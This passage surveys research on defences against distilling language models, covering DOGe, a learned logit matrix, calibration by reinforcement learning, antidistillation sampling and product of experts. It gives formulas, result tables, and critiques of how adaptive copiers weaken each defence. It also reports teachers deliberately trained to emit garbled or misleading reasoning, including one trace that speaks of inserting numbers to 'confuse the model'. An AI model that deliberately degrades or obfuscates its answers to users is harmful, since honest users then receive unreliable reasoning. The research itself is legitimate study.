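Li and colleagues say that ordinary users can't perceive the changes. A typical trace from the defended teacher contains more expressions of doubt and more checking than necessary. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 30 traces from each dataset and rated between 19% and 31% of them unnatural. Li and colleagues find this reassuring, but at that rate a customer would see an odd trace every few questions. They don't give the rate for the undefended teachers, whose traces may also be rambling.

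In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) got worse results when they applied DOGe to Gemma-3-12B, with Gemma-3-1B as the proxy. They found repetition loops in 4.5% of the answers and no final answer in 4.9%. In one trace they print, the teacher starts a word problem normally, inserts the Chinese for "more" into an English sentence, and then repeats a single character without end. The eggs example suggests why the training might favour such tokens.

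Those rates probably understate the problem. On 20 GSM8K questions, the average answer grew from 247 tokens to 1,465, which is unlikely unless most of the answers ran on. The teacher generated tokens as fast as before but took more than five times as long to answer the whole set. A customer who pays by the token would pay about six times as much.

The broken text did not prevent distillation either. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay trained a student on the teacher's unfiltered answers, the student reached 91% accuracy once they prompted it to state a final answer. The teacher usually went wrong late in its answer, so the student could learn from the correct reasoning before that point. They used $\lambda$ = 0.0001, the highest value their teacher tolerated.

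Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe DOGe traces that change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. One contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". They argue that a copier could filter out such traces, request them again, or have a small language model flag them. They considered DOGe impractical, because retraining a teacher's final layer on a few benchmarks tends to make the model forget other skills, so they did not test these countermeasures on it. The worry is reasonable, although the teacher's losses were small on the four tests in the original DOGe work. Both groups of critics were also promoting defences of their own.

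*The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that the original experiments on DOGe and the learned matrix did not include an adaptive student, such as a copier who cleans the data.

### Multiplying the logits by a learned matrix

In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Hao Fang and colleagues leave the teacher's weights unchanged and add a trained component that multiplies its logits by a matrix before the service turns them into probabilities. They want the new logits to keep the correct next token but reveal as little as possible about the text that led to it. They measure what the logits reveal with conditional mutual information, which CMIM reduces in classifiers.

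With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries, more than the teacher has parameters. Fang and colleagues instead use the identity matrix plus the product of two smaller matrices, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows, which together have 9.6 million entries. The product is zero at the start of training, so the logits initially pass through unchanged.

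They could not compute the conditional mutual information for a language model, because the possible texts and logits are too numerous. They use a proxy student in its place. At each step, they calculate how the proxy's weights would change if it learned from the original logits, and how they would change with the transformed ones. Calling these two directions $g$ and $g'$, the loss is

$$L_M=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p'\big)+\lambda\,\cos(g,\,g')$$

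where $p'$ stands for the transformed probabilities and $y$ for the correct token. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In training it fell from 1 to about −0.2, an angle of roughly 102 degrees. A step in the new direction therefore takes the proxy slightly backwards from where the original logits would have led it. MAD, one of the earlier defences for classifiers, also turns a proxy's updates aside, but it works out a new perturbation for each output, whereas one matrix serves every token.

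Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a fixed matrix can never increase the information they carry about the preceding text, but the proof does not show that the information decreases. A matrix of this form almost always has an inverse, in which case no information is lost and anyone who knows the matrix can recover the original logits exactly. The defence therefore seems to depend on students being trained directly on the transformed logits, and on the matrix staying secret. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof connecting the angle between the updates to the information they set out to remove.

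### The students' losses

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the reported accuracy of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues call this drop marginal, although it means 17 more wrong answers. The students' accuracy on the same test fell by 5.55 points on average, so the teacher's loss was more than half as large as theirs.

Every student trained half on the correct worked solutions and half on the teacher's logits. A copier could instead train on the solutions alone, so a student trained that way is the undistilled baseline. Fang and colleagues tried four distillation methods, and the table gives the best student from each set of four. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

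| Test | Student | Solutions only | Best with original logits | Best with transformed logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.40% | 52.60% | 46.60% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.80% | 34.40% | 29.60% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.80% | 25.80% | 19.80% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39% | 74.07% | 71.65% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83% | 63.76% | 58.53% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.85% | 48.14% | 42.91% |
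| MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.62% | 55.29% | 53.95% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 40.09% | 42.71% | 39.58% |

On MATH-500, no student of the defended teacher beat the baseline. On the other two tests, the best student still gained from the defended teacher in four cases, out of 13 combinations of student and test overall, by up to 3.26 points. The copiers also did not adapt to the defence, because Fang and colleagues chose each student's training settings to suit the original logits and kept them for the transformed ones.

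The proxy matters more here than in DOGe. When the student was the same model as the proxy, the defence lowered its GSM8K score by an average of 8.79 points, compared with 4.52 for other students. Even those other students came from the same two model families as their teachers, because comparing logits token by token requires a shared vocabulary.

### What the matrix protects when users see only text

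A copier using these methods sends the teacher a worked solution and needs a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Services that return only text already block the attack because they don't supply these logits. The matrix is useful to an owner who has a reason to keep releasing detailed probabilities.

It probably would not also spoil the text. In one GSM8K problem about birds in trees, the original teacher adds 21, 8 and 3, while the defended teacher lists the trees one by one and adds 7, 7, 7, 4, 4 and 3. Both get 32, and either solution would make a good training example. Fang and colleagues present such fluent, correct answers as an advantage of their method, but they benefit a student trained only on the text as well as users.

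Ngo and Chattopadhyay explain that an owner can defend against logit distillation by corrupting the probabilities behind a sentence while leaving the sentence readable, but must change the sentence itself to defend against a student that learns from text. A copier who collected many random samples might still pick up some of the matrix's distortion, because the service draws its tokens from the transformed probabilities. Fang and colleagues did not test students on text alone.

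### Why distillation sometimes fails by itself

Distillation can also fail when nobody is trying to prevent it. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes and then tried to deliberately weaken or strengthen them.

Much of their work concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own answers. The student answers a question, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token the student wrote. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^S,p^T)$, which penalises the student for writing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

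Zhan and colleagues compared Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models of different sizes and found five "traps". When they computed the divergence between teacher and student over the whole vocabulary, common tokens such as "the" and the comma dominated it, even where they had no bearing on the sentence. A student may then learn to match irrelevant probabilities. The amount of useful guidance also depends on the task. In maths, the teacher and student agree on most tokens, so the teacher gives useful guidance only at the few points where the reasoning could branch.

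Two measurement methods also cause problems for a copier. Scoring whole answers instead of individual tokens discards the teacher's probabilities for every token the student did not write. Estimating the reverse divergence from the teacher's answers instead of the student's is unstable, and the estimates ranged from almost zero to about 100 billion across tasks.

Zhan and colleagues also found that teachers can be unreliable at scoring answers. They compared a teacher's scores for right and wrong answers that a student had given to the same question. Gemma-3-12B scored the wrong answer higher on 22.8% of moderately hard maths questions. Qwen3-8B did so on 59.7% of questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Larger teachers were not reliably better.

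### One setting for both directions

Zhan and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the teacher with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They maximise

$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[R-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\theta},\,p^{T})+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\theta},\,p^{P})\big]$$

where $p^\theta$ stands for the teacher under training, $p^T$ for the original and $p^P$ for a small proxy. $R$ rewards good answers, and the term with $\beta$ stops the teacher from drifting too far from the original. The sign of $\eta$ sets the direction. A negative value brings the teacher closer to the proxy, which should make it easier to distil. A positive value moves it away.

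The defender scores an answer by subtracting the proxy's log-probability for it from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher writes two correct answers to a question. For the first, the log-probabilities are −40 from the teacher and −60 from the proxy, a gap of 20. For the second, they are −45 and −120, a gap of 75. Since both answers are correct, the teacher learns to prefer the second if $\eta$ is positive and the first if $\eta$ is negative. The log-probabilities are for whole answers, so the teacher and proxy can use different tokenizers. The usual form of DOGe, by contrast, needs a proxy with the teacher's vocabulary.

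They set $\eta$ to 1 or −1 and used Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B as the proxies. The students, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, then learned from the teachers' feedback on text the students had generated. BigMath is a collection of maths problems graded by difficulty, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Teacher and test | Teacher, original to harder | Student before distillation | From original teacher | From easier teacher | From harder teacher |
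|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, BigMath level 4 | 63.9% to 64.9% | 41.3% | 49.5% | 52.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, CommonsenseQA | 78.6% to 79.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 27.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 52.8% to 60.8% | 34.4% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BigMath level 4 | 62.5% to 65.1% | 52.6% | 50.2% | 61.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 83.7% to 83.9% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 26.3% |
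| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 65.5% to 68.3% | 29.7% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 12.3% |

Every student of the harder-to-distil teachers scored below its undistilled baseline, and most scored far below. The original Qwen3-8B also left its student slightly worse at maths, which supports the claim that ordinary distillation can fail without any defence. The easier-to-distil version of Qwen3-8B raised the same student almost 9 points above its baseline.

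These losses are much larger than those the matrix caused, but the experiment gives the copier unusual access. The student needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and few commercial services would provide them. Zhan and colleagues do not report results for a student fine-tuned only on a harder teacher's written answers, so it is unclear how well the method protects a text-only service. A copier who tests the student during training would also see the collapse and could return to the original student, losing the resources spent on the attempt.

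### What goes wrong in the misled students

Some of the collapse comes from students that can't finish an answer. One Qwen3-4B student correctly calculates that a farmer earns $18 from her eggs, then endlessly repeats the marker that closes its reasoning. Other students reach the right answer, check it, and change it to a wrong one. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teacher the same working up to that point, it kept the right answer in 89% to 95% of cases.

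Students distilled from teachers calibrated only on maths scored as low as 2.4% on CommonsenseQA, far below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores presumably understate the ability of some students. A copier might recover some of the lost accuracy by cutting off each response after its first complete answer, but Zhan and colleagues did not try this.

They argue that calibration works by strengthening the traps, but their measurements only partly support this. The teachers made harder to distil favoured wrong answers more often in seven of eight comparisons. For Gemma-3-12B on BigMath level 4, the rate rose from 22.8% to 38.5%. However, the divergence per token between Qwen3-8B and its student barely changed on the same test, from 0.208 to 0.207, although the student's accuracy fell by 31 points. The Gemma teacher made easier to distil diverged more from its student than the original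 teacher did on three of four tests. How poorly a teacher judges its student's answers therefore seems to explain calibration's effect better than the size of the divergence between them.

### One set of weights for every user

A defence trained into the weights spoils the reasoning shown to honest customers as well as to copiers. Zhan and colleagues put the question about the eggs to the teachers they had made harder to distil. Gemma-3-12B answered correctly, but its reasoning included the Swahili word for eggs, the chemical symbol for gold and the Fibonacci sequence. Llama-3.1-8B switched into French, deducted a 10% tax that wasn't in the question and wrongly answered $16.20. Accuracy figures capture the Llama teacher's mistake but not the Gemma teacher's digressions.

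The Qwen3-8B trace is stranger because the teacher writes about adding numbers that "don't affect the final answer but confuse the model". A reward based on log-probabilities would not obviously teach a model to describe such a plan. The teacher may have been following an unreported instruction, in which case retraining alone did not produce these traces.

Users can also get less accurate answers on subjects that the owner's retraining did not cover. When Zhan and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-8B on maths alone, its score fell from 65.5% to 48.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 32.1% to 19.5% on SuperGPQA. Gemma-3-12B lost 2.6 points on SuperGPQA and nothing on MMLU-Pro. Hartman and colleagues' warning about forgetting may therefore apply more to this method than to DOGe, whose tests showed no comparable loss.

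The strength of such a defence is fixed during training, so the owner can't raise it for a suspicious request and lower it for a trusted one. Changing it requires retraining the model. Calibrating one Qwen teacher took 141.5 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, while DOGe's fine-tuning took Ngo and Chattopadhyay about 80 minutes on a single, less powerful chip.

An owner who hosts the model can avoid part of this problem. Li and colleagues suggest storing both the normal and defended versions of the final layer and switching between them, which adds little overhead because the rest of the network stays the same. The matrix would be just as easy to remove. But the owner has to decide which customers get the defended version.

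Li and colleagues also recommend DOGe for models with published weights, where no such switching is possible. That seems optimistic because, as with the nasty teacher, anyone with the weights could retrain the final layer or replace it with the one from an undefended release of the same model.

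## Antidistillation sampling and product of experts: changing how each token is chosen

If a defence acts only when each token is chosen, the model's owner can adjust its strength or turn it off for any request. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) use a proxy student to work out which tokens would harm a copier's model. In *The Distillation Game*, Youssef Allouah and colleagues (2026) derive the same method from a more general rule and use that rule to design product of experts, a defence that needs less computation.

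### How one token would change a student

Training a student on a single token from the teacher changes the student's weights slightly to make that token more likely. The same change also makes the student a little better or worse at other tasks, including the one the defender wants to protect, such as solving maths word problems.

The defender estimates this effect on the proxy. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on the protected task, which is high when the proxy predicts good worked solutions badly. One training step of size $\eta$ on the token $x$ changes this loss by

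$$\Delta(x)=\ell\big(\theta+\eta\,\nabla\log p^{P}(x)\big)-\ell(\theta)$$

where $p^P(x)$ is the proxy's probability for $x$ given the text so far, and $\nabla\log p^{P}(x)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest. If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, learning the token makes the proxy worse at the task. The defender wants the teacher to write more tokens of this kind, as long as they are also tokens the teacher considers plausible.

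Calculating $\Delta$ directly would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the defender would have to compute 150,000 gradients and run the proxy through the whole task 150,000 times to choose each token.

### A shortcut through two copies of the proxy

For very small steps, the change in loss divided by the step size approaches an inner product of two gradients:

$$\frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta}\;\to\;\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta),\,\nabla\log p^{P}(x)\big\rangle$$

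An inner product has the same value in either order, so it also measures something else: how fast the token's log-probability rises when the weights move in the direction that makes the task loss worse. This is much cheaper to calculate, because a single direction serves for every token. The defender computes $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$ once and stores two copies of the proxy. One has its weights shifted a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $g$, which makes it slightly worse at the task, and the other has them shifted the opposite way. The estimate is

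$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(x)-\log p_{\theta-\varepsilon g}(x)}{2\varepsilon}$$

One pass through a copy gives its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so two passes give $\hat\Delta$ for every possible next token. The tokens with high values are those that a slightly worse student would be more likely to write. (The algorithm box in the paper compares one shifted copy with the original proxy, which also takes two passes.)

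For example, suppose the next token can only be A or B. The teacher gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the proxy gives 0.3 and 0.7. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the worse copy gives 0.297 and 0.703 and the better copy gives 0.303 and 0.697. Then $\hat\Delta$ is −1.00 for A and 0.43 for B, so training on A would help the proxy and training on B would harm it.

Savani and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. Much smaller shifts are lost to rounding errors in the models' 16-bit arithmetic, and much larger ones no longer approximate the gradient. On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the shortcut worked about as well as calculating the inner product exactly, but the exact calculation made sampling around eight times slower.

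### The sampling rule

The software then draws the next token from an adjusted distribution:

$$q(x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p^{T}(x)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary sampling from the teacher at temperature $\tau$. The second adds a bonus, scaled by $\lambda$, for tokens that would harm the proxy. In the two-token example at temperature 1, the probability of A falls from 0.80 when $\lambda = 0$ to 0.66 when $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.49 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.19 when $\lambda = 2$. When $\lambda = 2$, the teacher therefore usually writes the other token, which has a probability of only 0.20 under ordinary sampling.

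### What happened to teachers and students

Savani and colleagues protected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was also one of the teachers in the DOGe experiments. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the copier's student was Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers computed $g$ from the teacher's own solutions to 30% of the training questions, and the student learned from the teacher's traces for the other 70%. All the students were passive.

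They compared the method with raising the sampling temperature, which also makes the teacher less accurate. The comparison is useful because any defence that makes the teacher's answers bad enough will also make the student worse. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, the teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. A higher temperature that lowered the teacher's score by about 4 points left the student at 52%, while antidistillation sampling with the same drop in the teacher's score brought the student as low as 40%. On GSM8K, the student fell from 65% to 56% when the teacher fell from 90% to 89%.

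Making the GSM8K student do worse than its undistilled baseline required the teacher to lose much more accuracy. By that point, the teacher's accuracy was about 70% with antidistillation sampling and about 20% with temperature alone. In their conference slides, Savani and colleagues report that the teacher lost roughly 15 points of accuracy for a 30-point loss in the student. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the teacher lost about 20 points for a 40-point loss in the student. The ratio varies between tasks. According to the slides, when the teacher lost 5 points, students lost about 20 on one dataset, 10 on another and only 3 on the third, which was presumably the hardest, MATH.

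The teacher's scores probably make the defence look better than it is. After each trace, the researchers appended a heading for the final answer and the opening of an answer box, then let the model write up to 32 more tokens. A teacher whose trace never reached a conclusion could still score a point this way. In one trace they print, the teacher has to work out how many beetles the birds in a forest eat. It writes a long mix of English and Chinese fragments, gets as far as the number of birds, and runs out of space. After the appended prompt, it gives the correct answer, 1,080. A customer would have had to read the fragments and might not have received an answer.

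### From the proxy to a student the defender has never seen

The derivation covers a single tiny training step by the proxy on one token. A real student has different weights and takes thousands of larger steps, so the harm may not carry over to it. In the main experiments, sampling with a Qwen proxy did harm a Llama student, which is some evidence that it carries over. Savani and colleagues also tested a teacher, proxy and student from the same family, first Qwen and then Llama, and got broadly similar results.

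During training, the student's loss fell on the defended traces, as it would with any training data, but rose on held-out questions. The student was therefore learning what the traces contained while getting worse at the task.

Another test checked whether the calculation matters by replacing $\hat\Delta$ with a random disturbance of the same size. This version shuffled the values of $\hat\Delta$ among the tokens and flipped some of their signs, which destroyed the information about which tokens do harm. It protected the teacher less well at the same accuracy, so the proxy's gradients seem to give the defender real information about other students.

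Savani and colleagues also argue that the method is harder to reverse than a fixed distortion of the logits, which a copier could learn to undo from recorded inputs and outputs. They compare it to a stream cipher, which encrypts each piece of a message with a fresh piece of key. The comparison is generous because, although the adjustment changes with every new token, the same text always gets the same adjustment until the owner changes the proxy or $g$. Anyone can download the proxy used in these experiments, so most of the secrecy would depend on $g$.

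### Stray words and endless repetition

The printed traces show how the bonus changes the text. At a setting where the teacher scored 82% on GSM8K, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet correctly finds that she needs $5 more, then calls her "Stingy Betty" and inserts the word "beverage". At a setting where the teacher scored 71%, a trace about a painter's sales starts with "fiber" repeated over several lines and an apology for not being able to help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly.

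Such words probably appear because the rule sets no upper limit on the bonus, and a small change in the model's parameters can greatly change the log-probability of a rare word. Suppose the teacher gives an irrelevant word a probability of 0.0001, and its bonus $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 10. At temperature 1, the word's weight becomes $0.0001\times e^{10}$, or about 2.2. If the bonuses for all the other tokens are close to zero, their weights add up to about 1, and the software picks the irrelevant word 69% of the time.

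Libon and colleagues found that the stray tokens cluster at the start of the trace and between paragraphs. They also found that the defence changed the most likely token more often where the teacher was less certain. That fits the clustering, because there are many reasonable ways to begin a paragraph but usually only one way to finish a multiplication. Once the teacher has repeated a token a few times, the repetition makes the same token more likely to come next, and the trace often keeps repeating it until it reaches the length limit. In one example, the teacher writes "xD" dozens of times after correctly calculating that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog.

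In tests by Hartman and colleagues, the average defended trace was about 17% longer than a normal one. It contained about 600 repeated tokens, and about 59% of it was meaningless. But the damage depends heavily on $\lambda$. At the lowest setting Libon and colleagues used, most traces were still very clean.

### Settings that do not carry over

An owner has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial, and a value that works in one set-up can ruin the teacher in another. Hartman and colleagues used the original teacher and proxy and had another model, Qwen3-8B, rate the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness:

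| $\lambda$ | MATH: teacher's accuracy | MATH: rating | GSM8K: teacher's accuracy | GSM8K: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
| 0.08 | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
| 0.11 | 49.2% | 4.01 | 26.5% | 2.10 |
| 0.14 | 44.0% | 3.57 | 17.5% | 1.62 |
| 0.18 | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |

At a $\lambda$ of 0.08, the teacher lost less than a point on MATH and 50 points on GSM8K. Libon and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and GSM8K questions, but their teacher's accuracy stayed at 70% or more for every setting up to 0.107. The two groups may have extracted answers differently, which would matter a lot for traces that never finish. The traces printed in the original paper have much smaller values of $\lambda$. The one about the wallet has a $\lambda$ of about 0.0025 and a teacher accuracy of 82%, while Allouah and colleagues reached that accuracy at 0.052.

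The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the proxy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one of 1.5 billion and kept $\lambda$ at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21%. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.027 restored it. The default proxy in the released code can also be larger than the model it protects. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher has 1.5 billion parameters and the proxy 3 billion, with $\lambda$ at 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18 for low, medium and high strength.

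### One rule behind both defences

Allouah and colleagues treat the teacher's choice as a problem with a budget. Let $v(y)$ be the value of a response $y$ to a copier, meaning how much a student would gain by training on it. The owner wants to release responses with a low average value, but the released distribution $q$ must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the teacher's own distribution $p^T$, so that users still get recognisable answers. The best choice is

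$$q^{*}(y)=\frac{p^{T}(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger budget allows a larger $\lambda$. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as its value to a copier grows.

The proof is short. With a price of $1/\lambda$ on each unit of divergence, the owner minimises the average value plus that cost, and this total can be rewritten:

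$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[v]+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q,\,p^{T})=\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q,\,q^{*})-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\ln Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ gives the lowest total.

This leaves open how to measure the value of a response. If the value is the amount by which a small training step on the response would lower the proxy's task loss, then $v$ is $-\hat\Delta$ in the limit of small shifts, and the rule becomes antidistillation sampling at temperature 1. By the theorem, this is the best response to a student whose gains follow that measure, but experiments are needed to check whether they do.

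The theorem is also about whole responses, but the software has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. Both defences therefore approximate the rule by applying it one token at a time.

### Product of experts

A cheaper measure of value needs no gradients. Allouah and colleagues take the gap between the two models' log-probabilities, $\log p^T-\log p^P$. The gap is large where the teacher is much more confident than the proxy, which is plausibly where a student has most to learn. Putting this into the rule, and writing $\gamma$ for the strength, gives

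$$q(x)\;\propto\;p^{T}(x)^{1-\gamma}\;p^{P}(x)^{\gamma}$$

The software raises each model's probabilities to a power and multiplies the results, which is why the method is called a product of experts. The token choice depends only on the teacher's probabilities at $\gamma=0$ and only on the proxy's at $\gamma=1$.

In the two-token example with $\gamma=0.5$, the weight for A is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.3}=0.490$ and the weight for B is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.7}=0.374$. Dividing by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.43. The table sets this beside antidistillation sampling at $\lambda=0.5$:

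| Token | Teacher | Proxy | Value from the gradient | Value from the gap | Antidistillation sampling | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.43 | −1.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

A is the valuable token by both measures here, but the measures can differ, notably on irrelevant words. If the teacher and the proxy both give such a word a probability of 0.0001, the gap is zero and product of experts does not promote it, though antidistillation sampling may still give it a large bonus. A token needs some support from both models to score well under product of experts, so the text should stay readable.

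The drawback is that the gap is also where the larger model is worth paying for. In the published tests, $\gamma$ was 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH, so the proxy had more weight than the teacher. The sweeps stopped at 0.75 and 0.90 and did not include the proxy answering alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much better the defended teacher is than a free model its customers could download.

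Unlike DOGe, which moves the teacher away from the proxy, product of experts also moves it towards the proxy. When Zhan and colleagues trained teachers in that direction, the students learned more. They used a different distillation method, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the results suggest that a teacher's distance from a small model is a poor guide to how well students learn from it.

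### Protection and running time

Allouah and colleagues compared the two defences using the original teacher, proxy and student, at settings that gave the teachers similar accuracy. Generation time is relative to the undefended teacher's.

| Data | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student's accuracy | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.22% | about 57% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.13% | 34% | 2.93 |
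| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.61% | 39% | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 61.78% | 15.17% | 1.00 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.16% | 8.96% | 3.85 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60.07% | 9.00% | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling protected the teacher about 5 points better against a passive student, but adaptive students largely remove that advantage. On MATH, the two students were equally weak, but the experiment could not have detected a small difference because the standard errors over three runs were 1.30 and 2.86 points.

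Whether these students gained anything from the teacher depends on the baseline. The Llama student scored 0.76% on GSM8K with no fine-tuning and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone. Compared with those scores, both defended teachers were still very useful to a copier. However, a model without fine-tuning often fails because it doesn't present its answer in the expected form. Savani and colleagues measured the undistilled baseline more fairly by including worked examples in the student's prompt, which avoids this problem. On MATH, training on questions and answers alone gave 11.25%, higher than the student scored after distillation from either defended teacher.

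Antidistillation sampling is slower than product of experts because it runs the proxy twice for each token instead of once. Based on parameter counts, a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter teacher should need about 1.9 times the normal computation for antidistillation sampling and 1.4 times for product of experts. Savani and colleagues estimated that antidistillation sampling doubles the computation. The measured times are higher, especially for antidistillation sampling, perhaps because running several models in turn adds delays. If the times cover whole responses, longer traces would also increase them.

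A smaller proxy would reduce the delay but may also weaken the protection. With the 1.5-billion-parameter proxy on GSM8K, passive students scored 39.78% under antidistillation sampling, after the change in $\lambda$, and 45.24% under product of experts. Both scores were about 6 points higher than with the larger proxy. Product of experts still worked at its old setting, with the teacher scoring 78.00%.

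### How readable the traces are

To compare the text itself, Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade reasoning traces from 1 to 5. A trace earned 5 if a reader could identify every step, see its relevance and check it, and 1 if repeated or garbled text left nothing to check. They instructed the model to ignore length and style, and did not tell it which defence had produced each trace. Traces from product of experts received more high grades than those from antidistillation sampling on both GSM8K and MATH, and their grades were much closer to those of the undefended teacher.

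A person then graded 30 of the traces, ten from each kind of teacher, without knowing which teacher had produced each one. The person's grades differed from the model's by 0.40 points on average, and the model's were on average 0.13 points higher. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This supports using the model as a grader. Ten traces per teacher are too few to confirm the ranking of the defences independently, but the ranking also matches what one would expect from the two rules.

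In one printed example, the question is how many seats stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight seats when passengers may use only three quarters of them. The undefended teacher finds the answer, 24, then checks it so many times that it runs out of space. Product of experts gives four short steps and the right answer. The trace from antidistillation sampling repeats the question, inserts "raid" over and over, and contains no working. On another question, about how many countries some friends have visited, antidistillation sampling produces a long but clear solution, so its quality varies from one trace to the next.

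Product of experts often makes traces much shorter because it removes most of the teacher's usual hesitation and rechecking. Sometimes it also reaches the answer in a different way. Many users would welcome the shorter traces, but a copier may lose the attempts and corrections that teach a student how to recover from a mistake.

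## Antidistillation sampling tested against students that adapt

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling only on passive students, which learned even from traces that had broken down into endless repetition. A copier who read a few of those traces would probably treat them differently. Two 2026 studies kept the original teacher, proxy and student but let the copier adapt. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah and colleagues let the student learn more from some traces than from others. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, let the copier clean the text, repeat questions or write the first word of the teacher's reply.

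### How a copier should weight the traces

Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a game in which the owner moves first. The owner chooses the distribution of responses to release, $q$, and the copier then decides how heavily to train on each one. If $v(y)$ is the value of a response $y$ to the copier, the copier wants a training distribution $r$ with a high average value. But $r$ has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of $q$, because a copier can favour some of the released responses but cannot invent new ones. The best choice is

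$$r^{*}(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the weights sum to one and $\eta$ grows with the divergence allowed. When $\eta$ is zero, the student is passive. The owner's best response has the same form with a minus sign in the exponent, and the proof is the same apart from that sign.

Suppose a defence reduces the value of nine traces out of ten to 0 for the student but leaves the tenth clean, with a value of 4. A passive student gets an average value of 0.4. With $\eta=1$, an adaptive student gives the clean traces 86% of the weight and gets 3.4. Another defence might reduce every trace to a value of 0.6. It looks slightly worse than the first in a passive test, but an adaptive student still gets only 0.6 because no trace is better than the rest.

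An owner who expects an adaptive copier should therefore minimise $\ln\sum_y q(y)e^{\eta v(y)}$ instead of the average value. In the example, this quantity is 1.85 for the uneven defence and 0.6 for the even one. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies but do not build a defence from it. Antidistillation sampling and product of experts both come from the simpler problem in which the owner lowers the average value and the student does not react.

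In the experiments, the student estimated each trace's value during training by checking whether learning from it would lower the loss on a separate set of problems. Antidistillation sampling estimates much the same quantity on a proxy model. The copier has the easier job because it can measure the effect on its actual student and update the estimate as that student improves. In the printed examples, a clean solution about a driver's mileage scored high, while a trace about a spaceship that soon just repeats the word "raiding" scored low.

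### Five points of protection instead of 23

Allouah and colleagues trained a passive and an adaptive student on the same traces from each teacher:

| Data | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.22% | about 57% | 56.74% |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.13% | about 34% | 51.50% |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.61% | about 39% | 49.46% |
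| MATH | None | 61.78% | 15.17% | 15.29% |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.16% | 8.96% | 13.45% |
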